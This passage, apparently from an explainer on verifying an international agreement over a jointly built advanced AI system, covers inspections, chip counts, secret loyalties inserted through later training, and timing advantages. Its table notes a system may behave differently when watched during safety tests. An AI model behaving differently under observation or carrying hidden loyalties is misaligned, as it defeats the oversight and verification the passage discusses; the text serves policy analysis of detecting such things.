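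| Nobody used it early | Records from sealed computers | Insiders may have made a copy |
| Nobody has a better system | Chip counts, inspections and interviews | Hidden chips and unpublished methods |
| Each side can run its agreed share | Counts of chips and power supply | Shares can change later |
| The system is safe enough to release | The tests in the relaxation condition | The system may behave differently when watched |

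Goldstein and Salib want separate American and Chinese versions of the joint model, each adapted to its country's politics and values, which would make the fingerprint check harder. Inspectors could confirm that both versions started from the same model, but they would also have to examine the later training, because it might give one version a secret loyalty to the people who trained it or make it better at military planning. Planned Obsolescence argues that secret loyalties would be much harder to insert if outsiders could see how companies trained their models.

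Small differences in timing could matter too. If the system makes AI research ten times as fast, a government that gets it a week early gains ten weeks of ordinary research. The parties could reduce this risk by keeping the system in jointly guarded data centers and opening access to everyone at once, instead of delivering copies. They would have to keep guarding it together after the ban ended.

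After the release, unpublished methods would be the hardest thing to check, as they are during the ban. Limits on new training runs would give inspectors time to notice if one side started improving its copy faster than the other.
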